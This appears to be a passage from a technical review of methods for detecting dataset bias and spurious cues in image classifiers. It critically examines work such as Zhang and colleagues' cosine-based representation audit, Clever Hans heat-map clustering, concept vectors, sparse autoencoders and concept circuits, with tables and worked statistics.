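The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.2, and the rule can give misleading results. If the expected mean is 0.5 and the network's is 0.25, both distances exceed 0.2, so the pair counts as a failure mode even though the network has learned the right relationship, only more weakly than expected.

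### Accurate attributes with biased representations

The researchers trained one AlexNet on face crops from CelebA and another on the SUN Attribute database of 14,000 scene photographs. They used 24 of the database's 102 attributes because most of the others appear in very few images. For the scenes, they labelled 83 relationships as positive and 63 as negative.

On CelebA, the attributes "wearing lipstick" and "double chin" were among the four with the most biased representations. Yet the network's error rates on them were 8.1% and 4.5%, both below the average of 11.1% over all attributes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low error rate does not guarantee a good representation.

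The double chin is weak support for this, because few faces in CelebA have one. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) examined 5,068 pairs of duplicate CelebA faces, and only 6.8% of those faces were labeled as having a double chin. A network that always predicted "no double chin" would have had an error of 6.8% on them, so an error of 4.5% is not much better.

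Lipstick is a better case, since nearly half of the same faces have that label. On two faces, the researchers covered the mouth or pasted in another one, and the lipstick score hardly changed, so the network was apparently inferring lipstick from the rest of the face. This tests reliance directly, but two faces are only an illustration.

The lipstick labels may themselves depend on the rest of the face. When Wu and colleagues had two people label 1,000 CelebA crops independently, the two people disagreed about lipstick on 133. The network's predictions differed from CelebA's labels less often than their labels differed from each other. If the original labellers sometimes guessed from a face's make-up as a whole, a network that uses the same cue is reproducing how they labelled the images.

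### Seventy networks with graded bias

The next experiment bears directly on proportionality. Zhang and colleagues picked ten pairs of attributes at random from each dataset. For each pair, they removed a share τ of the training images in which one attribute was present and the other absent, then trained a new network on the remaining images. They used four values of τ for the faces (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and three for the scenes (0.5, 0.75 and 1), training 70 networks in total. At τ = 1, the two attributes always have the same label, so the network cannot learn from its training to tell them apart.

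The divergence usually fell as τ fell, which supports the view that the evidence a classifier learns depends on its training set. But the researchers stress that the bias in the representations was not proportional to the bias in the labels. The effect also differed greatly between pairs of attributes. A small bias between heavy make-up and a pointy nose caused a very large divergence, while a similar bias between "male" and "oval face" made little difference.

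The claim about proportionality needs care, because neither scale in this experiment is a natural one. Removing a share τ of the mismatched images multiplies the odds ratio between the two attributes by 1/(1 − τ)². The logarithm of the odds ratio is the weight of evidence that one attribute provides for the other when it is present, minus the weight when it is absent. Equal steps in τ are therefore very unequal steps in evidence:

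| Share of mismatched images removed | Odds ratio multiplied by | Added to the log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 75% | 16 | 2.77 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

The divergence on the other axis grows roughly with the square of the shift in the cosine. Even a network whose cosines followed the evidence exactly would not produce a straight line on such a graph.

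The differences between pairs are more informative, since the same τ adds the same amount to every pair's log odds ratio. But these differences could still have several causes. The pairs started with different associations in the original data, and removing mismatched images shrinks the training set more for some pairs than for others. Chance may also contribute, since the paper mentions no repeated runs from new random weights. The two pairs the researchers highlight also both include an attribute that people can hardly identify. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 490 of 1,000 faces for "pointy nose" and 466 for "oval face", close to the rate that coin tosses would produce.

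Hall and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison with a synthetic task they built to study bias amplification, running each setting 20 times. They inverted images in two classes, at a rate of ½ − ε for one and ½ + ε for the other, so that ε sets exactly how well inversion predicts the class. On pictures of clothing, the network's answers were as biased as the data when the data had no bias or complete bias. At levels in between, the answers were more biased than the data, and the gap generally grew with the data's bias until that bias was nearly complete.

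The next experiment replaced inversion with a second picture blended into the first. The network's answers were less biased than the data when the second picture was faint, and more biased when it dominated. Even an ideal classifier's answers exaggerate associations, but that doesn't explain why the second picture's visibility matters.

Visibility doesn't easily explain the results for faces, however. Heavy make-up and a person's sex are both easy to see, and a pointy nose and an oval face are both hard to judge, yet the two attributes in each pair behaved in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues say only that the network easily found correct patterns for "male" and "oval face". According to *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), it is still not fully clear how or in which settings networks exaggerate bias.

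### Predicting where a network fails

In the third experiment, the researchers checked their predicted failure modes against real errors. For each one, they compared the network's accuracy on test images with the predicted combination of attributes to its accuracy on test images that matched the attribute being estimated, whatever their other attribute. They also tested a rival method that used only label counts. It took the rarest combination of each pair of attributes as the failure mode and ranked the pairs by the entropy of their labels, which measures how evenly images are spread over the combinations.

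| Failure modes tested | Accuracy lost, label counts | Accuracy lost, cosines |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, top 5 | 13.73 | 33.59 |
| CelebA, top 10 | 10.37 | 25.85 |
| CelebA, top 25 | 8.45 | 17.83 |
| SUN, top 40 | 27.47 | 29.68 |
| SUN, top 50 | 23.67 | 26.87 |

The losses are in percentage points. For the top five combinations on CelebA, accuracy fell from 73.81% to 40.22%. The method found weaknesses in the face network, but on scenes it beat label counts by only 2.2 and 3.2 points.

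Zhang and colleagues argue that label counts cannot predict such failures because the outcome depends on how the network represents an attribute. Suppose most faces with attribute A also have attribute B, while half the faces without A have B. A network trained on these labels will probably treat B as a sign of A if it learns A from what faces with A have in common, but probably won't if it learns A from what faces without A have in common.

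The argument is sound, but the comparison doesn't test it well, because entropy is a poor measure of association. Two unrelated attributes have high entropy if both are common and low entropy if both are rare. The cosine method also used the human labels, while the entropy method did not. A fairer baseline would have taken the pairs that people called unrelated and selected those whose training labels were most strongly associated. If that baseline had done as well as the cosine method, there would have been no need to look inside the network.

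The method was also tested on held-out images with the rare combinations, and anyone who has such images with labels can measure the network's accuracy on each combination directly. The method is most useful when such images don't exist, as when τ = 1, but its predictions are also hardest to check in that case.

The blind spots are harder to accept than the failure modes. On CelebA, the five blind spots were that the network had not learned that "attractive" goes with earrings, neckties and necklaces, that chubby faces tend not to be oval, or that fringes ("bangs") tend not to appear with hats. On scenes, the largest divergence was 1.05, for an expected negative relationship between foliage and man-made things. The researchers attribute this to the many training photographs that contain both, which they call a typical dataset bias, and recommend collecting more images with only one of the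 two. But streets with trees are also common in the world, so the expectation may be wrong.

### Whether people know the right relationships

Zhang and colleagues concede that defining the true relationships is an open problem, and suggest asking several people. They add that one wrong label has little effect on an attribute's overall score, because the score averages over many pairs. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of a wrong label on blind spots and failure modes, because each is identified from a single pair.

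The main difficulty is attributes that are related only indirectly. Neckties and moustaches are on different parts of the body, but both are much more common on men. Zhang and colleagues allow three ways of handling such a pair. Labelling it "not related" catches a network that uses moustaches to detect neckties, labelling it "positive" accepts that, and anyone who is unsure can leave the pair out. Their own labels seem to treat similar cases differently. Among the examples in their published paper, five-o'clock shadow and arched eyebrows count as "not related", while rosy cheeks and sideburns appear in a group of probable relationships, presumably negative ones. The most likely reason to expect a relationship in either pair is that each attribute is linked to a person's sex. For such pairs, the method partly measures disagreement about what should count as evidence.

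The attribute labels are also unreliable. *MAAD-Face* (2020) reports that CelebA's labels were 85% accurate overall in a human check. Error rates vary widely between attributes. Wu and colleagues audited the 12 attributes on which people agree most, judging each face from a crop. They found no visible necktie in 30% of the faces labelled as wearing one, and no visible necklace in 55.8% of those labelled as wearing one. They suspect that the original labellers saw the whole photograph, in which the necktie was visible.

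Zhang and colleagues also trained their network on cropped faces, so it probably had the same problem. When the crop leaves out a necktie, the face is the only evidence for it, so it is reasonable for the network to use the moustache. More varied photographs would weaken the association between moustaches and neckties, but wider crops would include the necktie itself.

### Whether a network can supply its own standard

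The method derives the expected distributions from the network under examination, which assumes that the network has learned most attributes well. With 549 unrelated pairs, a few bad ones will stand out, but the assumption is riskier with only 18 probably positive pairs. If half of those had a mean cosine of 0.4 and half a mean of 0, the expected value would be 0.2, every pair would lie within 0.2 of it, and the method would find no blind spots.

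A bias that affects every attribute would go undetected even in the large group. Suppose the network predicted most attributes partly from whether the face looked male or female, and that this raised the mean cosine of all unrelated pairs to 0.3. Then 0.3 would become the expected value, and only pairs that departed from it would look suspicious. The method can find attributes that are more biased than the rest, but it can't show that the rest are unbiased.

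### What a local gradient leaves out

The researchers accept that a network's real representation is highly non-linear and that the weights describe it only near one image. They rely on the distribution over many images to compensate, but this may still miss some kinds of evidence. Suppose a network raises the lipstick score when either the lips or the eyelids are coloured, but no further when both are. On a face with both, a small change to either makes no difference, so the gradient gives both a weight of zero, even though removing both would lower the score.

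The choice of layer also matters because first-layer weights show which parts of the image the network uses and what sort of edge or colour it detects there. Two attributes could therefore share edges around the mouth for different reasons. The mask also stays the same for every image, which suits cropped faces because the mouth is always in about the same place. In scenes, a tree can be anywhere, which may be one reason for the method's small lead on SUN.

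Later research on *concept activation vectors* has run into related problems. Such a vector is the direction in a layer's activations that separates images with some feature from images without it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) argue that these vectors can't be consistent from one layer to another, can depend on where the feature appears in the image, and can mix several features together. They recommend computing the vectors for several layers and checking whether related concepts show the expected relationships, which is close to the idea behind the 2018 method. The review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that critics consider the cosine too crude for richer relationships, such as that of a part to a whole.

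A more serious question is whether similar vectors show anything about the network. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) trained two CNNs to recognise blond hair and computed concept vectors for CelebA's attributes in each. The cosine similarities between the vectors followed how often the attributes occurred together in the dataset, with one group of attributes typical of men and another typical of women. In a separate model that generates faces, adding the "necktie" vector to a face's representation also added a moustache and glasses.

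They then adjusted the vectors to make them perpendicular to each other, which brought every cosine close to zero. The new vectors still separated images with and without each attribute almost as well, and using the new necktie vector to add a necktie changed other features much less. Because the networks had not changed, the high cosines must have come largely from fitting each vector separately to images in which the attributes tend to occur together. A network can therefore represent two attributes separately even when their concept vectors are nearly parallel.

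This objection doesn't apply in the same way to Zhang and colleagues' method, which takes its weights from the network's scores instead of fitting them to labelled images. Unlike concept vectors, which describe what the network encodes, the resulting vectors describe what it relies on near each image.

### Successors

There seems to be no published replication of the 2018 experiments, but several later methods share their aim. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina et al., 2025) presents the closest one, which compares the network with its dataset without human-labelled relationships. For each pair of class and concept, such as "husky" and "snow", the method uses CLIP to estimate the share of the class's images that show the concept. It then trains a logistic regression to detect the concept from each layer's activations, and averages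 the predicted probabilities over the class. It measures the gap between the two sets of figures with a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. A graph shows which associations appear only in the dataset, only in the network, or in both.

This avoids arguments about what ought to be related, but it may not be the direct test of proportionality it appears to be. The figures may agree only because of how the logistic regression is fitted. Without a penalty on its weights, its predictions match the labels on average when both are weighted by the activation of any unit in the layer. So if a layer's activations identify huskies well enough, the average prediction for huskies has to equal the actual share of huskies with snow, at least on the images used for fitting. Late layers of an accurate network would pass this test even if snow had no effect on the network's answers.

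Other researchers have replaced test images with text. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) uses a model like CLIP, which allows written descriptions to be used instead of photographs to find the attributes that cause errors. The method needs a list of attributes prepared by hand. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) extends the method to any trained image classifier and uses a language model to propose the attributes.

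Zhang and colleagues hoped eventually to build the expected relationships into training. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* does something similar for objects and their usual surroundings. It trains a network to keep the features of a skateboard, for example, separate from those of the people who usually appear with it, so that the network can still recognise a skateboard on its own.

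## Detecting bias that nobody has named in advance

The cosine method compares only attributes that someone has already labelled. If half the smiling faces in CelebA had carried a photographer's watermark, the method would have missed it. Other methods search a network for such features without a full list of what to look for. A person still has to work out what each candidate feature is and whether the network's predictions depend on it.

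### Sorting heat maps

A heat map can reveal an unexpected cue, but inspecting thousands of them by hand is impractical. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, automated part of the search. Their procedure uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the pixels, to make a heat map for every picture of a class. It then links similar maps in a graph and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. The number of eigenvalues near zero, before a jump to larger values, is roughly the number of well-separated groups of maps. A person then looks at typical maps from each group.

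They tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, using an older classifier based on statistics of small image patches (Fisher vectors) instead of a CNN. The maps for "horse" fell into four groups. One centred on horses and riders, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two centred on a source tag, a small piece of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

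The procedure also found a problem in a deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same photographs. This network accepts only square pictures, so the software pads the edges of the others. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps from all twenty classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

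The groups reflect where the evidence is rather than what it is, so the same source tag produced two groups, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape. The opposite error, failing to separate a cue, is more serious. A cue in the same place in every picture of a class would not form its own group, and a cue spread over the whole picture, such as a tint, has no location to distinguish it.

### Starting from errors or from groups of people

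A search can also start from the network's mistakes. *VISCUIT* (Lee, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that clusters pictures by their last-layer representations and lists the clusters where accuracy is less than half the overall figure. It shows each of these beside the most similar high-accuracy cluster, along with the units that respond strongly to only one of the two.

In one demonstration, a ResNet-50 was trained to recognise smiles on a version of CelebA altered so that black hair and smiling occurred together more often. The network was 92.1% accurate overall, but only 36.4% accurate on one cluster of black-haired people, compared with 86.1% on the most similar successful cluster. Heat maps marked the forehead in an example from the failing cluster and the mouth in an example from the successful one.

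The last-layer representation largely determines the answer, so the pictures in a cluster tend to get the same answer. A cluster with low accuracy therefore consists mostly of the same mistake, which need not have a single cause. In another cluster, the network labelled everyone "not smiling" and was right 40% of the time. Brightening the pictures revealed text and stripes behind the people, and Lee and colleagues attribute the result to athletes in stadiums. They may be correct, but they did not remove the text to see whether the answers changed.

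Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020), in *InsideBias*, look for bias in pictures that the network gets right. They average each feature map over all positions and take the largest of these averages in the last convolutional layer, which they call λ. They compute λ for each group of people and then the *activation ratio*:

Λ = (λ of the group with the lowest value) / (λ of the group with the highest value)

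A ratio well below 1 suggests that the network responds to the groups differently.

Eight networks were trained to tell men's faces from women's, each on 18,000 pictures. Six had training sets in which 90% of the people came from one of three broad ancestry groups, and the other two had equal numbers from each group. The ratio was computed from only 15 faces. Every network classified these faces with almost complete confidence, so the answers showed no sign of bias.

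| Network design | Ratio, one group at 90% | Ratio, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.69 to 0.83 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.99 |

A cut-off between 0.90 and 0.93 would separate all eight networks, but that margin is narrow, and only two of the networks are balanced. The method can find a bias that has not shown up in errors, but someone must name the groups beforehand, so it cannot find a bias that nobody has thought of.

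A strong response also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The VGG network trained mainly on East Asian faces had an activation (λ) of 2.90 for that group, 2.89 for people of African or South Asian ancestry and 2.41 for people of European ancestry. On the full test set, it was least accurate for people of African or South Asian ancestry, even though its activation for them was almost as high as for East Asian faces.

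### Putting words to filters

Software that could name what each filter detects would help. In *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, Yang, Kim and Joo train a small model to convert a network's representation of a labelled object into a point in a word embedding, a space where words with similar uses lie close together. To describe a filter, they take the pictures that activate it most and give more weight to other filters that are active in the same places. The small model converts the result into a point, and the words nearest that point describe the filter. These can include words that were never labels in the small model's training data.

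When people judged the descriptions, the top word had a precision of 0.46 for the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection, the earlier automatic test. For the stage before that, the figures were 0.26 and 0.20. The method did best on a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, where it scored 0.74 and Network Dissection scored 0.70. Its typical error is to give a filter the wrong name, and on the ImageNet network wrong names were more common than right ones. The two methods sometimes gave the same filter different names, such as "stairs" and "ice skating rink" for one filter and "bridge" and "river" for another.

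To look for bias in MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the researchers trained a network to tell pictures of men from pictures of women. They described its filters and compared how often each was active for the two groups. The comparison turned up concepts such as food, which is not one of the collection's categories. It required gender labels, and it describes only the photographs. The researchers did not switch off any filters, so the comparison does not establish that the network used food to tell men from women.

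### Concept vectors that track something else

Computing a concept vector requires pictures with and without a named feature, but an auditor with no particular suspicion can test a whole library of named features. Researchers often judge a concept vector by how accurately it detects its concept in new pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that this accuracy can be misleading.

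For each of 148 kinds of object, they computed a vector in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then applied each vector to more pictures without the object and collected 50 false positives. Finally, they trained a second vector to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without the object, so none of the examples for the second "horse" vector contained a horse.

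On a balanced test set, where guessing scores 50%, the normal vectors averaged 81% accuracy and the vectors trained without the object averaged 74%. The mean cosine between the two was 0.62. For comparison, the cosine between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in the same room, was 0.44. At a cosine of 0.62, about 38% (0.62²) of the normal vector's squared length lies along the direction of the vector trained without the object.

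This can happen because the layer has far more activations than there are training pictures, so many directions separate the 100 pictures perfectly. The normal vectors did so for all 148 objects. Nothing in the training favours the object over its surroundings. The vector for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the vector for "building" often gave weight to the top corners of the picture, perhaps as a check for sky.

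The 74% probably overstates the role of surroundings. Some of the false positives for "horse" may be cows, and the legs and hide that cows share with horses are part of what a horse looks like. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define spurious features broadly, as any that predict the concept without being causally necessary for it.

Using a vector to detect bias risks blaming the wrong feature. A common test nudges the activations along the vector and records how often the probability of a class rises. With the "dog" vector, the probabilities of dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, while those of most other classes rose about half the time, as expected for an irrelevant concept. This suggests that the vector captured something about dogs. But if a vector for "snow" also tracks conifers, the same test could wrongly suggest that a network uses snow to recognise huskies when it uses the trees.

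Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors matched their concepts better when training also used the outline of the object, or gave each filter the same weight at every position. The match also depended on the layer, and in several late layers the "dog" vector did not noticeably favour dog breeds.

### Splitting activations into sparse features

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so its top pictures can be hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. For a list x of d activations, it computes

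z = TopK(E x) and x̂ = D z

The matrix E turns the d activations into a much longer list of features, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. The matrix D then computes x̂, a reconstruction of x, from the remaining features. Training adjusts E and D to bring x̂ close to x. Training needs no labels, so it can separate out features that nobody has thought to look for.

Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, trained a sparse autoencoder on Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects described in text and draws boxes around them. They named each feature by looking at the 64 examples from MS COCO that activated it most. Some features responded to animals, to parts of objects or to people playing on a field. One responded to boxes that contained hands. This feature was frequently active when the model predicted a knife or a mobile phone, sometimes where the object was missing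 or hard to see. They suggest that the model may sometimes use the hand as a shortcut.

The evidence shows only that the hand feature and the knife and phone detections occur together, not that the feature affects detection. They would also occur together if the model recognised a half-hidden phone by its edge and registered the hand separately. The paper doesn't report how often the feature is active when the model detects no knife or phone, which would help to show how specific the association is. The BlueGlass software includes a tool for changing activations while a model is running. Setting the hand feature to zero would have shown how many knives and phones disappeared from the results, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

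The general weakness of sparse autoencoders is that they are trained to reproduce activations, regardless of how those activations affect the classifier's answer. They can learn features that account for much of a layer's activity but have no effect on the answer, and leave out features that decide the answer because they vary so little.

### Concept circuits

A list of features doesn't show how one affects another. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, map the connections between features in vision transformers. Each layer of a transformer has a block that processes every token separately. They train a second model, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate these blocks using sparse features. Each feature s has an encoder vector e(s), the pattern that activates it, and decoder vectors d(s, l), which describe what it adds to each later layer l. The connection from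 feature s to a later feature t is

w(s→t) = [ Σₗ d(s, l) ] · e(t)

where the sum runs over the layers between them. It is large when what s adds resembles what activates t. It depends only on the transcoder's weights and is therefore the same for every picture. But it can also be large by accident, between features that are hardly ever active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply it by the share of cases in which both are active:

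ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t both active) × w(s→t)

The features and these adjusted connections make up the *global concept circuit*.

To check that the circuit describes the network, they chose 50 ImageNet classes, fixed the ten features most strongly connected to each class at their average values, and measured accuracy again. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Network | Intact | Ten random features removed | Ten strongest by w removed | Ten strongest by ŵ removed |
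|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 66 | 48 | 22 |
| DINO | 76 | 73 | 67 | 62 |
| Trained with labels | 70 | 66 | 60 | 44 |

The large drops in the last column are good evidence that the networks rely on these features. Small differences are weaker evidence, since removing random features from CLIP raised its accuracy by six points.

#### How the circuit flags a suspect

To find spurious features for a class, the method starts with a late feature that strongly influences the class's logit. It then measures how strongly each earlier feature connects to this late feature, and how often the two are active together in pictures of the class. The pictures come from three collections so that the results don't depend on the bias of any one.

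If an earlier feature, such as a dog's body when the alternative is a cat, is often present but weakly connected, it probably doesn't distinguish the class from others. If a feature is often present and strongly connected, Chen and colleagues call it causal. If it is strongly connected but seldom present, they call it spurious. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this rule picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". An earlier study by other researchers had picked out the same features.

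A rare feature can still be reliable evidence. Even if few pictures of freight cars show graffiti, its presence favours "freight car" if graffiti is rarer still in pictures of other classes.

However, the rule would miss the best-known spurious features, which accompany their class most of the time, as water does with waterbirds and grass with cows. Such a feature is strongly connected and often present, so the rule would classify it as causal. Using three collections helps only if they differ in this respect. If people everywhere photograph hummingbirds at feeders, the feeder will look causal too. Also, one of the three collections is ImageNet, on which the network was trained.

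The rule may also raise false alarms. Chen and colleagues describe a strong connection between features that rarely occur together as a typical accident of the raw weights. Multiplying each weight by how often the features are active together reduces such accidents, but a large enough raw weight would still produce a strong connection. They tested removing the strongest features for each class, but do not report removing the graffiti or feeder features to see whether the network's answers changed. They also acknowledge that the circuits do not fully capture causal relations and reflect the transformer's attention steps only indirectly.

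#### Removing the background from Waterbirds

A further experiment did remove suspected features, although it used known backgrounds to find them. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's representations of the Waterbirds pictures. They computed one circuit from pictures with water and another from pictures with land, and assumed that features found in both described the birds. Then they replaced each feature found in only one circuit with its average value.

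Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, and accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Removing the same number of strongly active features at random gave 22% and 100%, respectively, so the choice of features mattered.

But both reported groups are on land, and a general shift towards answering "waterbird" would also raise accuracy on waterbirds and lower it on landbirds. If the classifier's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a shift that lowers landbird accuracy by three points would raise waterbird accuracy from 48% to about 64%. Results for landbirds on water would distinguish the two explanations, because removing the background cue should raise accuracy on those images, while a general shift would lower it.

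### Whether explanations alert people who don't know what to look for

An explanation method can point to the right feature without anyone recognising it as a problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* on networks whose faults they had planted, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

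To check whether a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. The network's score was the percentage of these pictures that it then moved to the class that had carried the cue in training. They called a network spurious if it scored above 85%, and normal if it scored below 10% for every cue and class. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of network, using heat maps, concept vectors and a method that ranks training pictures by their influence on an answer.

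Heat maps and concept vectors could reveal the tag and the stripes when the tester knew the cue, but they were less effective for the blur. None of the methods could reliably expose the fault when the tester did not know the cue and had only pictures without it. When an X-ray has no tag, the network can use only the bones, so its heat map may look like that of a network without the fault. Heat maps also appeared to show reliance on a cue in networks that did not use it.

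Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No type of explanation helped participants spot the unreliable networks if they had not been told about possible cues. Among those who had been told, only concept vectors helped, and only when the cue was visible.

These results are compatible with the discovery of the source tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed a collection in which a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. Someone who can search the training pictures has a much better chance of finding such a cue than someone with a clean test set. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

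### Testing whether the network relies on the feature

The main objection to most of these methods is that finding a feature in the activations does not show that the output depends on it. Grounding DINO, for example, may encode hands only because people are among the objects it has to find. Three kinds of test can show whether the output depends on a feature.

*Removing the feature* from the activations is the most direct test. The tester replaces the feature's value with its average, which may disturb the network less than setting it to zero, and records how much the difference between two logits changes. As a control, the tester also removes random features that are equally active. If the logit difference stays the same, the network may still have a second copy of the information elsewhere. A change is hard to interpret when the feature mixes concepts, since removing a direction that combines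 snow with conifers removes both.

*Editing the picture* avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on interpreting the activations. Lapuschkin and colleagues' test of the source tag is a good example, because they tried both removing the tag and adding it. To test the hand feature, one would paint out the hand and leave the phone, then show the network an empty hand. An edit can affect a network just by looking strange, so the tester should also make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture. A network trained on pictures without the cue is another useful control.

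Retraining on a corrected set tests whether a classifier relies on a cue because of its training data. In the horse example, one could remove the tags, retrain and see whether the reliance disappears. The correction must not create a new cue. If someone blurs the corner of only the tagged horse pictures, the blur will identify horses as well as the tag did. The same share of pictures in every class should therefore get a blurred corner.

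Retraining a network can reveal how its training set affects its accuracy. Serna and colleagues trained a VGG network mostly on pictures of people of European ancestry, and it was 96.7% accurate for that group and 92.5% for East Asian faces. When they used the same number of pictures divided equally among the groups, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 4.3 percentage points to 0.9.

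### A bias of the dataset or a quirk of one network

The source tag shows that whether a dataset is biased and whether a classifier uses that bias are separate questions. The dataset was biased because tags were associated with horses in its photographs. But the deep network trained on those photographs hardly changed its answer when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out. Whether a classifier used the tag therefore depended on the classifier as well as the dataset.

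Telling the cases apart requires counting how often the cue appears with the class and training several new networks on the same data. The count should use the pictures as the network receives them, because the aeroplane padding was not in the stored photographs. Correcting the training set and retraining then tests the explanation.

| Cue goes with the class in training | New networks that rely on it | After correcting the set | Likely origin |
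|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nearly all | Reliance disappears | Dataset bias |
| Yes | Only some designs | Reliance disappears in those | Dataset bias that only some designs exploit |
| No | Few or none | No consistent change | Quirk of one network |
| No | Nearly all | Reliance remains | Earlier training or the design |

The face networks come close to this design, because Serna and colleagues changed the majority group while keeping the architecture and the number of pictures the same. Each of the six networks trained on a skewed set was most accurate on that set's majority group. Any one of these results could be due to chance, but if each network's best group were random, the probability of all six matching would be 1 in 729.

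A few extra training runs can be enough to rule out that a cue is a quirk of one network, but not to confirm that it is. Suppose chance leads one network in five to rely on a cue. The probability that four new networks would all rely on it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so that result would point strongly to a shared cause. The probability that none of the four would rely on it is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and even a cue that half of all networks pick up would be absent from all four 6% of the time. The new networks should also start from fresh random weights, because networks that start from the same pretrained network may share a quirk of that network, which would then look like a bias of the dataset.

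## What a trained network reveals about its training set

An auditor who has a network's training pictures can count how often a cue appears with a class, correct the set and retrain. Someone who has only the network can't do any of this, but on the recoverability reading, they could still infer what the training set contained. Dai came across a possible example while testing networks on pictures that belonged to none of their classes.

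### Noise that networks call a bird

Dai's cat–dog network classifies every image as either a cat or a dog, even an image of a ship. It classified 93.1% of ships, 91.9% of aeroplanes and 85.7% of frogs as cats, although Dai had expected the results for such pictures to be random. Horses were the only unseen class that it mostly classified as dogs (72.5%), and it classified every image of random noise as a cat. The aeroplane–dog network classified 95.1% of ships and 99.7% of noise images as aeroplanes, and 85.6% of horses as dogs.

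This may happen because missing features count as evidence too. In the earlier invented example, the lack of a dog-like muzzle favoured "cat", and the lack of a four-legged body favoured "aeroplane". Ships and noise lack both features, while horses have four legs and a long muzzle. But this is only a guess, because the training loss doesn't determine a network's answers to pictures so unlike its training set.

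Networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes classified nearly all noise images as birds. The result held when Dai retrained from new random weights or used other architectures, such as VGG-16. Dai therefore suspected that a property of the dataset caused this, and looked for it in several ways.

The last layer computes each class's logit as w·x + b, where x is the final representation and b is a constant for the class. The constants alone do not explain why the network classified noise as "bird", because w·x was not small for noise and "bird" did not have the largest b. If noise had activated none of the filters, x would have been close to zero and the class with the largest b would have had the highest logit.

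Dai then considered whether bird pictures vary so much that they cover the region of pixel space where noise lies. Clustering the raw images showed nothing unusual about birds. Dai also suggested a dataset bias, such as birds photographed against noise-like backgrounds, but did not check for one. A first step would have been to measure the fine texture of each class's backgrounds, and a proper test would have been to retrain the network with the birds on other backgrounds.

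Dai averaged the last convolutional layer's activations over each class, treated noise as an eleventh class, and found that the noise average was closest to the bird average. This does little to explain why the network labels noise "bird", because the network computes its label from those activations, so noise with that label is likely to have activations close to those of birds. Dai concedes in the conclusion that the question has no reasonable answer yet.

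### Whether the favourite class comes from the data

Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, ran a similar test on four other CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 noise images. ResNet56 classified all of them as birds, but DenseNet40 classified all of them as cats. PyramidNet110 classified 95% as cats and DiaResNet164 classified 77% as cats, and both classified the rest as birds. The class a network assigns most often to noise therefore depends on more than the dataset. The dataset may still limit which classes are likely, since no network assigned any image to the other eight. If each network's most frequent class were drawn at random from the ten, the four networks would share two classes or fewer only 6.4% of the time.

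Menn and colleagues suggest that cats and birds appear in so many shapes and postures that a network learns few specific features for them and uses them as default answers. On ImageNet, four networks each had a different default answer: chain mail, prayer rug, doormat or window screen. All of these contain grids or other simple patterns, and the researchers propose that networks start from such basic classes and keep them if they detect nothing else. The two explanations differ, and the researchers tested neither. Noise may also simply look more like a doormat than like most other things in ImageNet.

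A network can favour one class even before training. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, prove that design choices such as depth, activation functions and max-pooling can make an untrained network give every input the same label. This probably doesn't explain the preference for birds in Dai's results. Random starting weights are equally likely to favour any of the ten classes, so new weights should usually have changed which class was favoured.

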